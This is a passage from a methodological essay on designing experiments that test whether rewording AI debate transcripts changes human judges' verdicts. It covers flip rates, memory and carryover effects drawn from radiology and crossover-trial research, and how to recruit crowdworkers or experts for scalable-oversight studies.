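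The experiment has strengths as a test of persuasion. The researchers preregistered it and gave the devices to the truthful and untruthful sides equally often, so the result isn't just a change in accuracy. The experiment is a much weaker test of wording, because some devices changed the content. The plan for verbosity called for an additional supporting reason. The opponent's turns came from the original debate and couldn't respond to that reason, and a sensible judge might give some weight to an unanswered argument. Adding a fallacy also changes more than the wording. Jargon is the closest to a meaning-preserving edit, and the interval for its effect includes zero.

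The researchers also used six language models to screen the manipulated debates. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the side with the device and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point effect was measured on debates that passed this screening, so the average effect without it could be smaller.

The main statistical model has one baseline for all debates and no term for the story. This omission probably has little effect on the estimate, because each story had as many debates with the device on one side as on the other. It matters more for the margin of error, because the model treats 369 verdicts as independent although they concern only 68 debates about four stories. If the devices work better in some stories than in others, the interval understates the uncertainty about detective stories in general. The planned 5 judges per manipulated debate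 and 20 per original were also too few for the squared-shift bound. With verdicts near an even split, noise would add about 0.06 to each squared shift, whereas a shift of 8.6 percentage points squared is only about 0.007.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison is also between different stories. Speaking first may be an advantage, or order may have made no difference and the clues may have pointed to the culprit in two stories and to the innocent suspect in the other two.

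The reported *p*-value, below 0.001, doesn't show whether speaking order or story difficulty explains the result, because it reflects the number of judges and not the number of stories. If order had no effect and two stories were easier, randomly choosing two stories in which the truthful side speaks first would pick both easy ones one time in six. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from that of difficulty. The 8.6-point result doesn't have this problem, since each story included devices on both sides.

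### Different cases in different versions

Once judges have learned the task, they can judge more than one debate. In a crossed design, one group reads the original versions of some debates and the reworded versions of others, and a second group gets the opposite assignment.

| | Debates 1–10 | Debates 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Original | Reworded |
| Group 2 | Reworded | Original |

This design identifies the same quantities as fully separate groups, but keeps differences in the groups' general leanings from biasing the average. For example, if the outcome is the share of verdicts for the speaker whose words change in the reworded version, group 1 might favor those speakers by 6 points more than group 2, whatever the wording. In debates 1 to 10, group 1 judges the originals, so its leaning raises their share and makes the measured shift 6 points too low. In debates 11 to 20, group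 1 judges the reworded versions, so the shift is 6 points too high, and the average over all 20 debates is correct.

The experimenter can also study whether some judges are more sensitive to wording than others by comparing how often each judge sides with the edited speakers in the two versions. If each judge sees ten debates in each version, one judge's result is mostly noise, but the pattern across many judges can be informative.

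This design requires more debates and a longer session. The main threat is that one case influences the next. A judge may tire, or learn to distrust quotations after one debater misuses them. If the edits make one speaker in every other debate unusually polite, the judge may start to notice the politeness.

Shuffling the case order for each judge spreads the effects of fatigue and learning evenly across the two versions. It doesn't stop judges from noticing a pattern, which is another reason to keep the edits small and balanced across positions and answers. The experimenter can also estimate the shift from each judge's first case alone, which gives a small between-subject experiment that no earlier case could have affected. If the shift is much larger or smaller in later cases, earlier cases are probably affecting later verdicts, or judges are changing how they read.

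### Both versions of the same case

Of the three designs, only the within-subject design yields a flip rate. It also needs a retest group for each version, so experimenters should randomly assign judges to four sequences: original then reworded, reworded then original, original twice, and reworded twice. Each judge has to read every case twice, and has to come back for the second reading if there is a delay between the two.

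List describes three assumptions that within-subject designs need in addition to the usual ones. For debate judges, these are that every judge completes both readings, that verdicts would not drift between readings for some other reason, and that the first reading does not influence the second. Good payment helps with the first assumption, and randomizing the order of versions helps with the second. The third is harder to satisfy, partly because judges may remember the case or guess what the study is about.

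A judge who realizes that she is reading a reworded debate might repeat her verdict to seem consistent, or decide that wording shouldn't matter and correct for it. Both reactions would hide an effect. She might also look for the change, conclude that the experimenters made it for a reason, and reverse her verdict because of it. List calls this heightened attention to the change sensitization, and notes that when economists vary a price, people nearly always respond more strongly if each person sees several prices than if each sees only one.

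Subtracting the retest flip rate doesn't remove sensitization, because judges who read the same text twice have no edit to notice. Suppose 5% of the judges who get both versions reverse their verdicts only because they notice the edit. This adds 5 percentage points to the excess flip rate, the same amount as a rewording that shifts every judge's choice probability by 22 points.

List's preferred remedy is what he calls a stealth design, in which participants do not notice the treatments. His card dealers did not know about the experiment, and they met so many customers that one more man or woman did not stand out. Debate judges know they are in a study, but the experimenter can truthfully describe it as research on how people decide between arguments. She can mix the repeated cases with others and keep the edits short. After the last verdict, she can ask what the judge thought the study was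 testing and whether any case seemed familiar.

In the detective-story experiment, the questions about bias came after the verdict, so they could not prompt anyone to look for it while deciding. Of the 88 people who correctly named the side with the device, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the device may have led them to discount the argument, or rejecting that side may have made them quicker to call it biased. An experimenter who drops every judge who guessed the purpose may therefore be selecting judges by their verdicts. She should keep them in the main analysis and separately report the result without them.

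### Does seeing both versions change the effect?

Most of the direct evidence comes from survey experiments. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs in six studies. Asking the same people more than once tended to give the same results as the standard design with separate groups, but with much greater precision. Only one of the six studies showed each person both versions. It asked about support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", two wordings known to get different answers.

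Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalyzed those data. Support on a three-point scale was 0.289 points lower for "welfare" when they used only each person's first answer, and 0.278 points lower when they used both. Seeing the other wording first hardly changed the estimate, and using both answers reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) did find a difference in a much larger replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They ran six experiments with 13,163 American adults and randomly varied the design. Effects were slightly but consistently smaller when people answered more than once. They still recommend repeated questions for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias.

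Three of their experiments showed each person both versions, but two of those changed more than the wording. One varied whether affirmative action was for women or for racial minorities, and the other varied whether a clinic was a quarter of a mile or two miles away. The evidence on pure rewording therefore still depends heavily on the welfare question, and "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may not mean quite the same thing.

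Seeing both versions can matter more when the difference is conspicuous. List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which people rated a car salesman's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who read only the $250 scenario, 36% called the lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who read both, presumably because $250 looks minor next to $1,000. Only 100 people took part, half of them in each design. If those who read one scenario were evenly divided, the percentages represent 9 of 25 people and 9 of 50, a difference that chance could explain.

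Framing studies point in the other direction. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave people both frames of the same problem and measured how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. People who enjoyed it were about as susceptible as everyone else to the first frame they saw. But they answered more consistently across the two frames, which suggests that some of them recognized the problem and matched their earlier answer. A within-subject study that looked only at consistency would have made them seem more resistant to framing than they were when they had seen only one frame. Similarly, careful debate judges might rarely change their verdicts in an experiment that shows them both versions, but still be swayed by a debater's phrasing in practice, where they would see only one.

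In a 2012 review, Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn concluded that both designs have merits and that the choice should depend on the question and the setting. A one-sentence edit in a long debate transcript is far less conspicuous than a repair bill that quadruples, which suggests that the reassuring survey results may apply to debates. But a debate about dead fish in a lake is easier to remember than one survey question among dozens. Nobody seems to have compared the designs on debate transcripts, so an experimenter who chooses the within-subject design should build that comparison into her study.

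She can do this at no extra cost, since the first readings alone form a valid between-subject experiment, as both List and Liu and Zhang point out. The first readings give a net shift free of carryover, which is any influence of the first reading on the second verdict. The second readings, from judges who switch versions, give another estimate. Averaging the two is more precise but can introduce a bias. If the true shift is *τ* and carryover changes the shift measured at the second reading by *δ*, the average of the two estimates is

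*τ* + *δ*/2.

Suppose the true shift is 10 points and 30% of judges repeat their first verdict at the second reading. Those judges give the verdict that belongs to the other version, so their second readings show a 10-point shift in the wrong direction. The other 70% show a 10-point shift in the right direction, so the second readings overall show a shift of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The first readings show the full 10 points, so *δ* is −6, and the combined estimate is the average of 10 and 4, which is 7, or 3 points too low.

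Carryover does not bias the average effect when it is equal in both orders. If every second verdict is 5 points more favorable to the edited speaker, whichever version came first, the 5 points cancel when the results from the two orders are averaged.

Liu and Zhang show that researchers should not combine the first and second readings just because a test finds no difference between their shifts, since that test is weaker than the test for the effect itself. When they subtracted 0.20 scale points from one group's second answers in the welfare data, creating a carryover bias, the test still found no difference. They recommend deciding on substantive grounds whether carryover is likely to be equal, and reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the welfare data, the 95% interval for the combined estimate would reach zero only if *δ* were about 0.43 points, which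 is larger than the measured effect. In a debate experiment with a smaller effect, a smaller *δ* could overturn the conclusion, so the main estimate of the net shift should come from the first readings.

Whether each judge should see one version or both depends mostly on what the study is meant to estimate, and then on how hard judges are to recruit and how noticeable the edit is.

| Aim or constraint | Design | What to report | Main precaution |
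|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a phrasing helps its speaker, with plenty of judges available | Different judges for each version | Net shift | Compare dropouts and exclusions between versions |
| Answer the same question with judges who are scarce or costly to train | Different cases in different versions | Net shift | Check the result against each judge's first case |
| Find out whether a phrasing helps in some debates and hurts in others | Either of the designs above, with many judges per version | Average squared shift, corrected for noise | Keep negative estimates in the average |
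| Measure how often individual judges change their verdicts | Both versions of the same case | Excess flip rate, plus the net shift from first readings | Retest both versions and ask about the study's purpose at the end |
| Support a claim that wording has little influence on anyone | Both versions of the same case | Upper limits on the excess flip rate and the net shift | Include a positive control and check whether judges were hiding inconsistency |
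| Test a conspicuous edit, such as a change of tone or length | Different judges for each version | Net shift | Keep each judge to one debate if the style is easy to recognize |

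## Memory and order when a judge reads a case twice

A flip rate depends on two readings by the same judge, so anything she carries over from the first reading can distort the rate. A judge who reads about the dead fish twice may remember her first verdict or the oxygen measurement, want her verdicts to match, or have become better at judging debates. Subtracting the retest flip rate for exact copies from the flip rate for paraphrases removes these effects only if they are equally strong in both.

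### Four influences on the second verdict

| Influence | Usual effect on flips | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the verdict | Fewer, because the judge repeats it | She overcorrects for her memory |
| Remembering the facts | Fewer, because the same points come to mind | She has thought about the case since, or looked it up |
| Wanting to appear consistent | Fewer | She wants to seem open-minded |
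| Practice or fatigue | Fewer with practice, more with fatigue | Practice makes her notice arguments on the other side |

Memory can change a reader's answer even when she isn't trying to repeat an earlier one. In *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, Haygood and Evans (2018) describe how Haygood, a radiologist, found two nodules on a chest X-ray while taking part in a colleague's experiment. She was about to move on when she recognised the image, remembered that it had three, and kept looking until she found the third. Haygood and Evans also point out that a reader may try so hard to ignore her memory that she talks herself out of the right interpretation.

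Judges' wish to appear consistent is hard to counteract. The experimenter could tell them that changing their minds is fine, but that would reveal that some cases repeat.

Practice and fatigue affect how often judges flip, even when they have forgotten the case entirely. A judge who picks A with probability 0.7 at first and 0.9 after practice will flip 34% of the time, compared with 42% if she had stayed at 0.7. A tired judge who slips from 0.9 to 0.7 will also flip 34% of the time, compared with 18% if she had stayed at 0.9.

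Radiology gives mixed evidence about which is more likely. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which people read 27 to 100 cases in a session. In sessions of 60 or 100 cases, readers either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms as time went on, but neither change appeared in sessions of 27 or 50. The ASCO Post's *Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Mammograms* describes a later study in which readers improved during a session, finding cancers at the same rate while sending fewer women for further tests. Debates take much longer to read than X-rays, so judges may tire after far fewer of them.

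### How memory can hide an effect or create a false one

Suppose that, without memory of their first verdict, 25% of judges would change it after rereading the same transcript, and 30% would change it after reading the altered version. The alteration then adds 5 percentage points. If 40% of the judges in each group remember their first verdict and repeat it, only the other 60% can change theirs. The observed rates fall to 15% and 18%, a difference of 3 points. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the alteration affects verdicts but would underestimate the size of the effect.

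The error is worse if judges recognise exact copies more often than paraphrases, as seems likely. Take a rewording that does nothing, so that the true flip rate is 25% in every group. If 40% of judges recall and repeat their verdict on a copy, and 30% do so on a paraphrase, the observed rates are

0.6 × 25% = 15% for copies and 0.7 × 25% = 17.5% for paraphrases.

The experimenter would report an excess of 2.5 points, even though the wording had no effect. A real shift of about 16 points in every judge's choice probability would produce the same excess. Recruiting more judges would only make the false result look more certain.

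Let *R* be the true retest flip rate and *F* the true flip rate across versions. If a share *m* of judges repeat from memory on copies and a share *k* on paraphrases, the observed excess is

(1 − *k*)*F* − (1 − *m*)*R* = (1 − *k*)(*F* − *R*) + (*m* − *k*)*R*.

The first term is the true excess, reduced by memory. The second term is spurious, and it is zero only if judges remember copies and paraphrases equally well. With the true excess of 5 points, and recall of 40% for copies and 30% for paraphrases, the observed excess is 6 points. This is close to the true value only by chance, since 3.5 of the points come from the wording and 2.5 from memory.

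The formula assumes that judges who remember would otherwise have flipped as often as the rest. If the judges who remember best are those who were sure of their verdict, memory prevents fewer flips and both errors are smaller.

### What studies of medical readers show about delay

In a reader study, doctors interpret the same images under two conditions, such as on film and on a screen. Researchers usually leave a gap, called a washout period, between the readings so that the doctors forget the images. Haygood and Evans collected several tests of how well this works.

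| Delay | Readers and images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 radiologists, chest X-rays | Recognised 65% of repeated images |
| None | X-rays of varied bones and joints | Recognised 72% |
| One to three days | 24 radiologists, chest X-rays | Correctly sorted 67% of images into new and old |
| About 50 days | Radiologists in the same research as the top two rows | Recognised 50%, the level expected from guessing |
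| Two to three years | 4 radiologists, mammograms from their own past work | Recognised 1 of 28 |

The last result comes from Hardesty and colleagues (2005), who mixed each radiologist's old cases with other radiologists' cases. Only one radiologist identified one of his own cases, and he interpreted it differently the second time. There were only 28 chances to recognise an image, so the data are compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 16%. A two-year delay is also impractical for most debate studies.

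Conscious recognition is also an imperfect guide to whether memory affects a judge's answer. Haygood and Evans describe an accidental experiment by Kallergi, who had two readers interpret whole-body scans of thyroid cancer patients. While she was away, they read the scans again within two days, this time with additional high-resolution images. They insisted they did not remember the first reading. She had them repeat the second task a month later, and the results differed significantly from both earlier sets, which had resembled each other. Unconscious memory could explain this, but so could a change in the readers' habits over the month, and there were only two readers.

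In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011), the study with the delay of one to three days, readers recognised some images but did not interpret them more consistently than the others. They were slightly less consistent on the images they recognised, though the difference was not statistically significant. Assuming that everyone who recognises a case repeats her verdict therefore probably overstates the effect of memory.

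Professional advice on washout varies. The College of American Pathologists (2021) strongly recommends at least two weeks between viewing a specimen on a glass slide and on a screen. The comparison checks whether both methods lead to the same diagnosis, so remembering the first diagnosis would make the new method look more reliable than it is. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment*, non-binding US guidance on software that helps radiologists detect disease, includes an appendix on sources of bias in reader studies.

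Practice varies even more. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* reviewed 45 pathology studies. Their washouts ranged from 7 days to 2 years, and 13 studies reported none. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory could affect the results. The median gap was 14 days, and 15 of the experiments showed at least one condition in the same order to every reader. *Bringing light to the reading room* used a gap of more than six months because of the 2011 finding.

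Haygood and Evans think three or four weeks between readings is probably enough and more than seven is unnecessary. They think balancing the order of the conditions matters more, and that a researcher who does so can skip the delay if necessary. That advice suits a comparison of average accuracy, where memory helps each condition equally often, but not a flip rate, because memory prevents flips whichever version comes first.

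### Do these delays work for debates?

Judges will probably remember a debate for longer than a radiologist remembers an X-ray. A debate takes minutes to read, whereas the chest X-rays in the immediate test appeared for three seconds each, and people remember things better when they study them for longer. A debate should also be easier to remember because it has a plot and names, and because the judge has to weigh its arguments.

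Distinctive cases are also easier to remember. Haygood once recognised an X-ray after four years because a tumour had visibly enlarged the channel that carried its blood supply. On other occasions she started to interpret an ordinary chest X-ray again seconds after finishing it. A debate about a paint factory and dead fish is probably more like the X-ray with the tumour. In another experiment that Haygood and Evans describe, people recognised 67% of pictures when all of them showed the same kind of scene, such as a forest, but 85% when the pictures came from four kinds. Debates on unrelated subjects would therefore be easier to remember than debates on a single subject.

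Other evidence suggests that judges would forget faster. People generally remember pictures better than text, and none of the respondents in Clayton's surveys reported noticing the repeated question. But those respondents saw a table of candidates' attributes, which is much blander than a debate.

The false excess depends on the difference in recall between copies and paraphrases. Exact wording usually fades from memory before content does. A few minutes after reading, a judge might notice that a sentence has changed. A month later she might remember the factory and the biologist but not how either debater phrased anything. Copies and paraphrases would then feel equally familiar, so a delay could remove most of the false excess even if many judges still remembered the case.

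The experimenter can use a pilot to decide how long to wait between readings. People who will not serve in the main study read a dozen debates and return after one week or four. They then see copies and paraphrases of those debates, along with new ones, and say which cases they have read before. If they recognise copies and paraphrases equally often after four weeks but not after one, the longer delay is worthwhile. A pilot is also safer than guessing which debates are memorable. Three radiologists who tried to predict which chest X-rays their colleagues would recognise did no better than chance, though they succeeded with more varied images.

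### Remedies and what they cost

Three or four weeks between readings is a reasonable starting point, but more judges drop out as the delay grows. If 5% of the remaining judges dropped out each week, 81% would be left after four weeks and 70% after seven. Real losses can be heavier. *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy* describes a study with a six-week gap in which 71 doctors enrolled and 38 completed both rounds, though some may have left before the first. In the seven-month fingerprint retest, 72 of 169 examiners remained.

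Short delays also make a real difference harder to detect, because judges may remember their first verdict and repeat it. With the true flip rates of 25% and 30%, if memory made 40% of judges repeat their verdict, detecting the difference would take about 90% more judges. Losing 40% of judges would raise the number needed by about 67%, without creating a false excess.

Dropout could still distort the comparison if judges expecting a copy left at a different rate from those expecting a paraphrase. The experimenter can prevent this by randomly choosing the version for the second reading only after the judge has returned, so that the assignment can't affect who drops out. The results may still apply only to judges who return, who may be more careful than average.

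Mixing repeated cases with new ones, called fillers, makes the repeats less obvious. If half of the second session consists of fillers, judges produce half as many second verdicts per hour, but the experimenter can randomise the fillers' wording too and use those verdicts to estimate the net shift. Fillers on similar subjects hide the repeats better, but a judge may confuse the facts of one case with those of another.

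The experimenter should shuffle the cases again for the second session, because recognising one case can remind a judge of the next. People also tend to remember the first and last items in a series best. The experimenter should check that the shuffle works, since some random-number generators return the same list every time.

**Balanced order of versions.** Half of the judges who get both versions should read the original first. Let *p* and *q* be a judge's choice probabilities on the original and reworded versions at the first reading, and *p*′ and *q*′ those at the second. If both orders and both retest groups are equally large and nobody remembers her verdict, the excess flip rate is

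(*p* − *q*)(*p*′ − *q*′).

Practice or fatigue that adds the same amount to *p* and *q* leaves this unchanged. For example, let *p* be 0.7 and *q* be 0.5, and let both rise by 0.1 at the second reading. Judges flip 46% of the time when the original comes first and 50% when the reworded version does, for an average of 48%. The average retest rate is 44%, so the excess is 4 points, the same as it would be without the rise. An experimenter who always showed the original first would report an excess of 2 points, and one who always showed the reworded version first would report 6.

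It is better not to tell judges beforehand that cases will repeat, because they may try to memorise their verdicts or hunt for differences. This risk may be modest. In *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge*, Haygood, Liu and colleagues warned 8 of 13 radiologists that they would have to identify repeated X-rays. According to Haygood and Evans, both groups finished well within the 40-second limit, so the warned readers apparently didn't take extra time to memorise the images. The experimenter can truthfully say that some cases may resemble others, and explain the repeats afterwards.

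**A recognition question at the end.** After the last verdict, the judge sees the opening of each repeated case, along with the openings of some debates she has never read, and says which seem familiar. The unread debates show how often she claims to recognise something by mistake. If judges recognise 50% of the repeated cases but also claim to recognise 20% of the new ones, a simple guessing model gives a true recognition rate of

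(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 37.5%.

Calculating this rate separately for copies and paraphrases gives rough values for *m* and *k* in the formula for the observed excess. Asking earlier would alert judges to the repeats, but a judge asked at the end may recognise a case only because the question prompted her. The question takes little time, but it can't detect memories the judge is unaware of.

### Why judges who recognised a case should stay in the analysis

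Discarding every judge who recognised a repeated case may leave copy and paraphrase groups that are no longer comparable, because recognition depends on both the version and the judge.

In this invented example, the rewording again has no effect. Half of the judges are decided and half are torn. Without memory, decided judges would flip 10% of the time and torn judges 40%, so the true flip rate is 25%. A judge who recognises a case repeats her earlier verdict. Torn judges recognise 20% of cases in either version, while decided judges recognise 60% of copies but only 40% of paraphrases.

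| | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flip rate | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Observed, all judges | 18% | 19% | 1 point |
| Observed, without judges who recognised the case | 30% | 27.1% | −2.9 points |

Dropping the judges who recognised a case replaces a small overestimate of the effect with a larger underestimate. It removes more decided judges from the copy group, and those who remain there flip more often. The experimenter might then find no effect when the real one is 3 points.

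The main analysis should include judges who recognised a case, but she should also report the result without them, as with judges who guess the study's purpose. She can exclude memorable debates as long as she does so before the main study and removes both versions. The 2011 X-ray study contains similar advice, based on its finding that readers recognised images with striking abnormalities more accurately.

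### Separating period, sequence and carryover

An experimenter estimating the net shift from both readings has to separate the effect of the rewording from carryover, a period effect and a sequence effect. A period effect changes second verdicts regardless of which version is read second. A sequence effect is an overall difference between judges who read the versions in different orders, perhaps because one group happened to lean toward the edited speakers. Medical researchers face the same problem in a crossover trial, in which each patient receives two treatments in random order.

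The table gives invented shares of verdicts for the edited speaker. The rewording adds 10 percentage points, and the second reading adds 4, whichever version the judge reads second.

| Order | First reading | Second reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then reworded | 50% | 64% | +14 |
| Reworded, then original | 60% | 54% | −6 |

Half the difference between the two changes is (14 + 6)/2 = 10 points, which is the true net shift. Their average is 4 points, which is the period effect. If one group favored the edited speakers by an extra 6 points, both of its shares would rise by 6 points and its change would stay the same.

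Carryover biases the estimate. Suppose judges who read the reworded version first remain more sympathetic to its speaker, which raises their share on the second reading from 54% to 58%. Their change is then −2 points, and the estimated shift falls to (14 + 2)/2 = 8 points.

The retest groups can correct this error. In the same example, judges who read the original twice move by 4 points, and those who read the reworded version twice move by 8. Comparing groups that started with the same version gives 14 − 4 = 10 points and 8 − (−2) = 10 points. The correction works when carryover depends only on the version a judge read first, but fails when she repeats her verdict from memory. If 30% of judges repeat themselves and there is no lasting sympathy, both comparisons give 7 points instead of 10.

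Because a verdict has only two options, only judges who change their verdict between readings inform the analysis. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* illustrates the method with 67 patients who received a drug and a placebo in separate periods. Among those who got the drug first, 7 had a normal heart reading in one period and an abnormal one in the other, and the normal reading came first for 6 of them. Among those who got the placebo first, 6 changed, and the normal reading came first for 2 of them. If the drug did nothing, the two proportions should differ only by chance. The simplest test for paired data pools all 13 patients and ignores the order, which assumes that there is no period effect.

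### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

Statisticians once recommended a two-stage procedure. The researcher first tested for carryover by comparing the sum of each patient's two results between the two treatment orders. She then analyzed both periods unless the test was significant, in which case she analyzed only the first period, which no earlier treatment could have affected.

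Freeman showed in 1989 that this rule produces too many false positives. If one group has more patients who would do well on any treatment, its sums will be higher and the test will suggest carryover. The researcher then analyzes only the first period, where the same group will make its treatment look better. Comparing each patient's results between the two periods would have removed this imbalance.

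Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 trials with neither a treatment effect nor carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 should have given a false positive, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. In 99 trials the carryover test wrongly indicated carryover, so the procedure used the first-period comparison, which has a nominal error rate of 5% but gave a false positive in 48 of them. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, note a similar problem with confidence intervals, which can contain the true effect far less often than they should. Senn (2022) reports, in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, that researchers were still using the procedure more than thirty years after Freeman's paper.

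The test can also miss real carryover, as it did in Liu and Zhang's reanalysis of the welfare data. In an example from *Crossover trials*, 29 children took a drug for bed-wetting. The standard analysis estimated that the drug added 2.04 dry nights in 14, with a standard error of 0.62. Allowing for carryover reduced the estimate to 0.45 and raised the standard error to 1.37, although the test for carryover was not significant (*p* = 0.20). The chapter recommends using knowledge of the treatment to decide how long its effects last. For debates, that knowledge would have to come from a recognition pilot.

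### Using only the first readings

An experimenter who estimates the net shift from first readings alone should commit to that before seeing the data. Discarding the second readings lowers precision. Under Kabaila and Giri's model for continuous measurements, it doubles the margin of error if people differ from one another as much as one person's answers vary between occasions. When researchers are unsure whether carryover exists, Kabaila and Giri's calculations favour separate groups over a crossover trial with the same total number of measurements, unless people differ from one another far more than one person's answers vary. An experimenter interested only in the net shift should therefore usually spend her money on more judges instead of second readings.

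The flip rate has no such fallback. If recognition differs between copies and paraphrases, the experimenter can only report how much of the excess flip rate for paraphrases might be due to memory. For example, judges might flip on 15% of copies and 17.5% of paraphrases, and recognise 40% of copies and 30% of paraphrases. If recognition had no effect on verdicts, the excess is 2.5 points. If judges always repeated their verdict when they recognised a case, all the flips came from unrecognised cases. The flip rate among those cases is 25% for both copies (15/0.6) and paraphrases (17.5/0.7), so the excess is zero.

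## Crowdworkers or domain experts

Participants should resemble the people who will judge debates in practice. If an AI company plans to use trained contractors, it will learn little from a study of untrained students, however many take part. Contractors who judge all day under a time limit also judge differently than they did on their first afternoon. Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should therefore write a description of the target population, including its training, pay, time per case and access to software.

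Neither crowdworkers nor domain experts are perfect substitutes for the future judges in scalable oversight, who may face questions beyond any specialist's knowledge. The best guide to choosing between them is the gap between what the judge knows and what the question requires. A lake ecologist is a good stand-in if she can't settle the debate herself, but a bad one if she already knows the answer. A crowdworker has a similar gap on much easier questions, but lacks the background an ecologist would use to weigh an unfamiliar argument.

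### How knowledge and carelessness distort the results

Experts are more likely than crowdworkers to know the answer already and ignore the transcript. Khan and colleagues describe the same problem with model judges whose knowledge matches the debaters'. Suppose a panel of experts knows the answer in 60% of the debates and has to rely on the transcript in the other 40%, where a new phrasing shifts their verdicts by 10 points. The panel's shift across all the debates is 4 points. If crowdworkers, who know none of the answers, shift by 10 points, expertise will seem to more than halve the effect of wording, even though the experts were just as easy to sway when they had to rely on the transcript.

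The experimenter can check for this problem by asking people from the same population to answer the questions without a transcript. In Khan's study, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so a debate could still improve their accuracy a lot. Carro and colleagues instead asked each participant for an answer before the debate, and these answers were 48.5% accurate on average across their experiments. Asking the judges themselves shows which answers each one already knew, but a judge who has already given an answer may stick to it. It is safer to choose the debates based on a separate group's answers. The experimenter can then ask each judge, after her last verdict, which answers she already knew.

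Careless judges distort the results differently depending on how they answer. Suppose attentive judges flip 25% of the time on retest and 29% across versions, with a net shift of 20 points. If a fifth of the judges instead click at random, and so flip half the time, the flip rates rise to 30% and 33.2%. The excess flip rate falls from 4 points to 3.2, and the net shift falls to 16 points. Judges who always click the answer on the left never flip, as long as the answers stay in place. They also shrink the excess and the net shift, but they lower the retest flip rate. A normal retest rate therefore doesn't prove that the judges were paying attention.

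### Whom earlier studies recruited

Human studies of AI oversight have ranged from a handful of participants to several hundred. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the smallest. Its participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot rather than judging debates, but the recruitment problem was the same.

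| Study | People kept | Recruitment and training | Workload per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 8 of 10 | Hired and trained by a data-labelling company | 100 questions with the chatbot, 100 without |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 of 30 | Referral-based platform, one week of training, one week of filtering | 47 questions in the test phase |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 of 650 | Prolific, screened for beliefs about COVID-19 | 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies on average |
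| Carro and colleagues | 507 of about 690 | Prolific, native English speakers with a 95% approval rate | One debate or consultancy |

Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to each of two tasks and paid them at least $20 an hour. The small group allowed close contact, and each participant sent several pages of comments about what worked. But on each task, one person did far better without the chatbot than the other four, scoring 84% against their 57% on exam questions and 89% against their 49% on timed reading questions. The researchers dropped both people because the experiment was meant for participants who lacked the knowledge or skill that the model could supply. They thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating.

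They also acknowledge that dropping the two created a selection effect. A rewording study can avoid most of this effect by setting a limit on unaided accuracy in advance and testing people on separate questions before they read any transcript. With five judges, excluding one also changes the result a lot. If one judge moves by 30 points and the others don't move, the average shift is 6 points with her and zero without her.

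Michael and colleagues recruited experienced debaters for their study of debates about short stories. Their skill made the debates a better test of the method, which assumes that each side can find the flaws in the other's case. But it also limits what we can learn from the study about ordinary judges. An experienced debater may notice a rhetorical trick that others miss, or may reward a polished performance out of habit. Because each debate had only one wording, the study can't show which tendency is stronger.

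Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour and trained recruits extensively. Recruits answered 24 easy questions and saw the correct answer after each one. They then answered 24 hard questions from the same source as those in the experiment, without ever seeing the answers, and the researchers used the results to choose whom to keep. Withholding the answers is also a good rule for a rewording study, because a judge who learns the answer to a case will repeat it at the second reading.

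The filtering rule is harder to copy. To avoid selecting people by accuracy, Khan and colleagues removed those in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group, along with those who wrote poor explanations. But agreement depends partly on consistency. Suppose a judge shares the group's preferences but gives the opposite answer 5% of the time. She will agree with the group on 95% of cases and flip on 9.5% of retests. If she gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, those figures become 85% and 25.5%. Removing people who disagree therefore removes many of those who flip most. That is appropriate if the company will filter its own judges in the same way. Otherwise, the study will make the company's judges look more stable than they are.

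Khan's platform also generated a new transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question and format. Disagreements between those judges therefore reflect differences between transcripts as well as between people, so the data can't replace a pilot in which several judges read the same text.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 candidates to find 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among sceptical ones, and chance could explain the smaller figure. A study that recruited only one group could have reported that group's figure as the benefit of debate. However, screening excluded about nine in ten candidates, and a panel built to be half sceptical does not match the proportions of any real population. To estimate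 the effect in a real population, the experimenter has to weight the two groups by their actual sizes.

Carro and colleagues recruited the most people and asked the least of each, a single verdict. The large sample let them cover 100 questions, but every judge was new to the task. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour across their five experiments. They excluded about 27% of recruits from the analysis. Some had failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and others were removed at random to balance the groups by prior belief. The attention check was a question about an uncontroversial point in the debate, so passing it didn't depend on the verdict.

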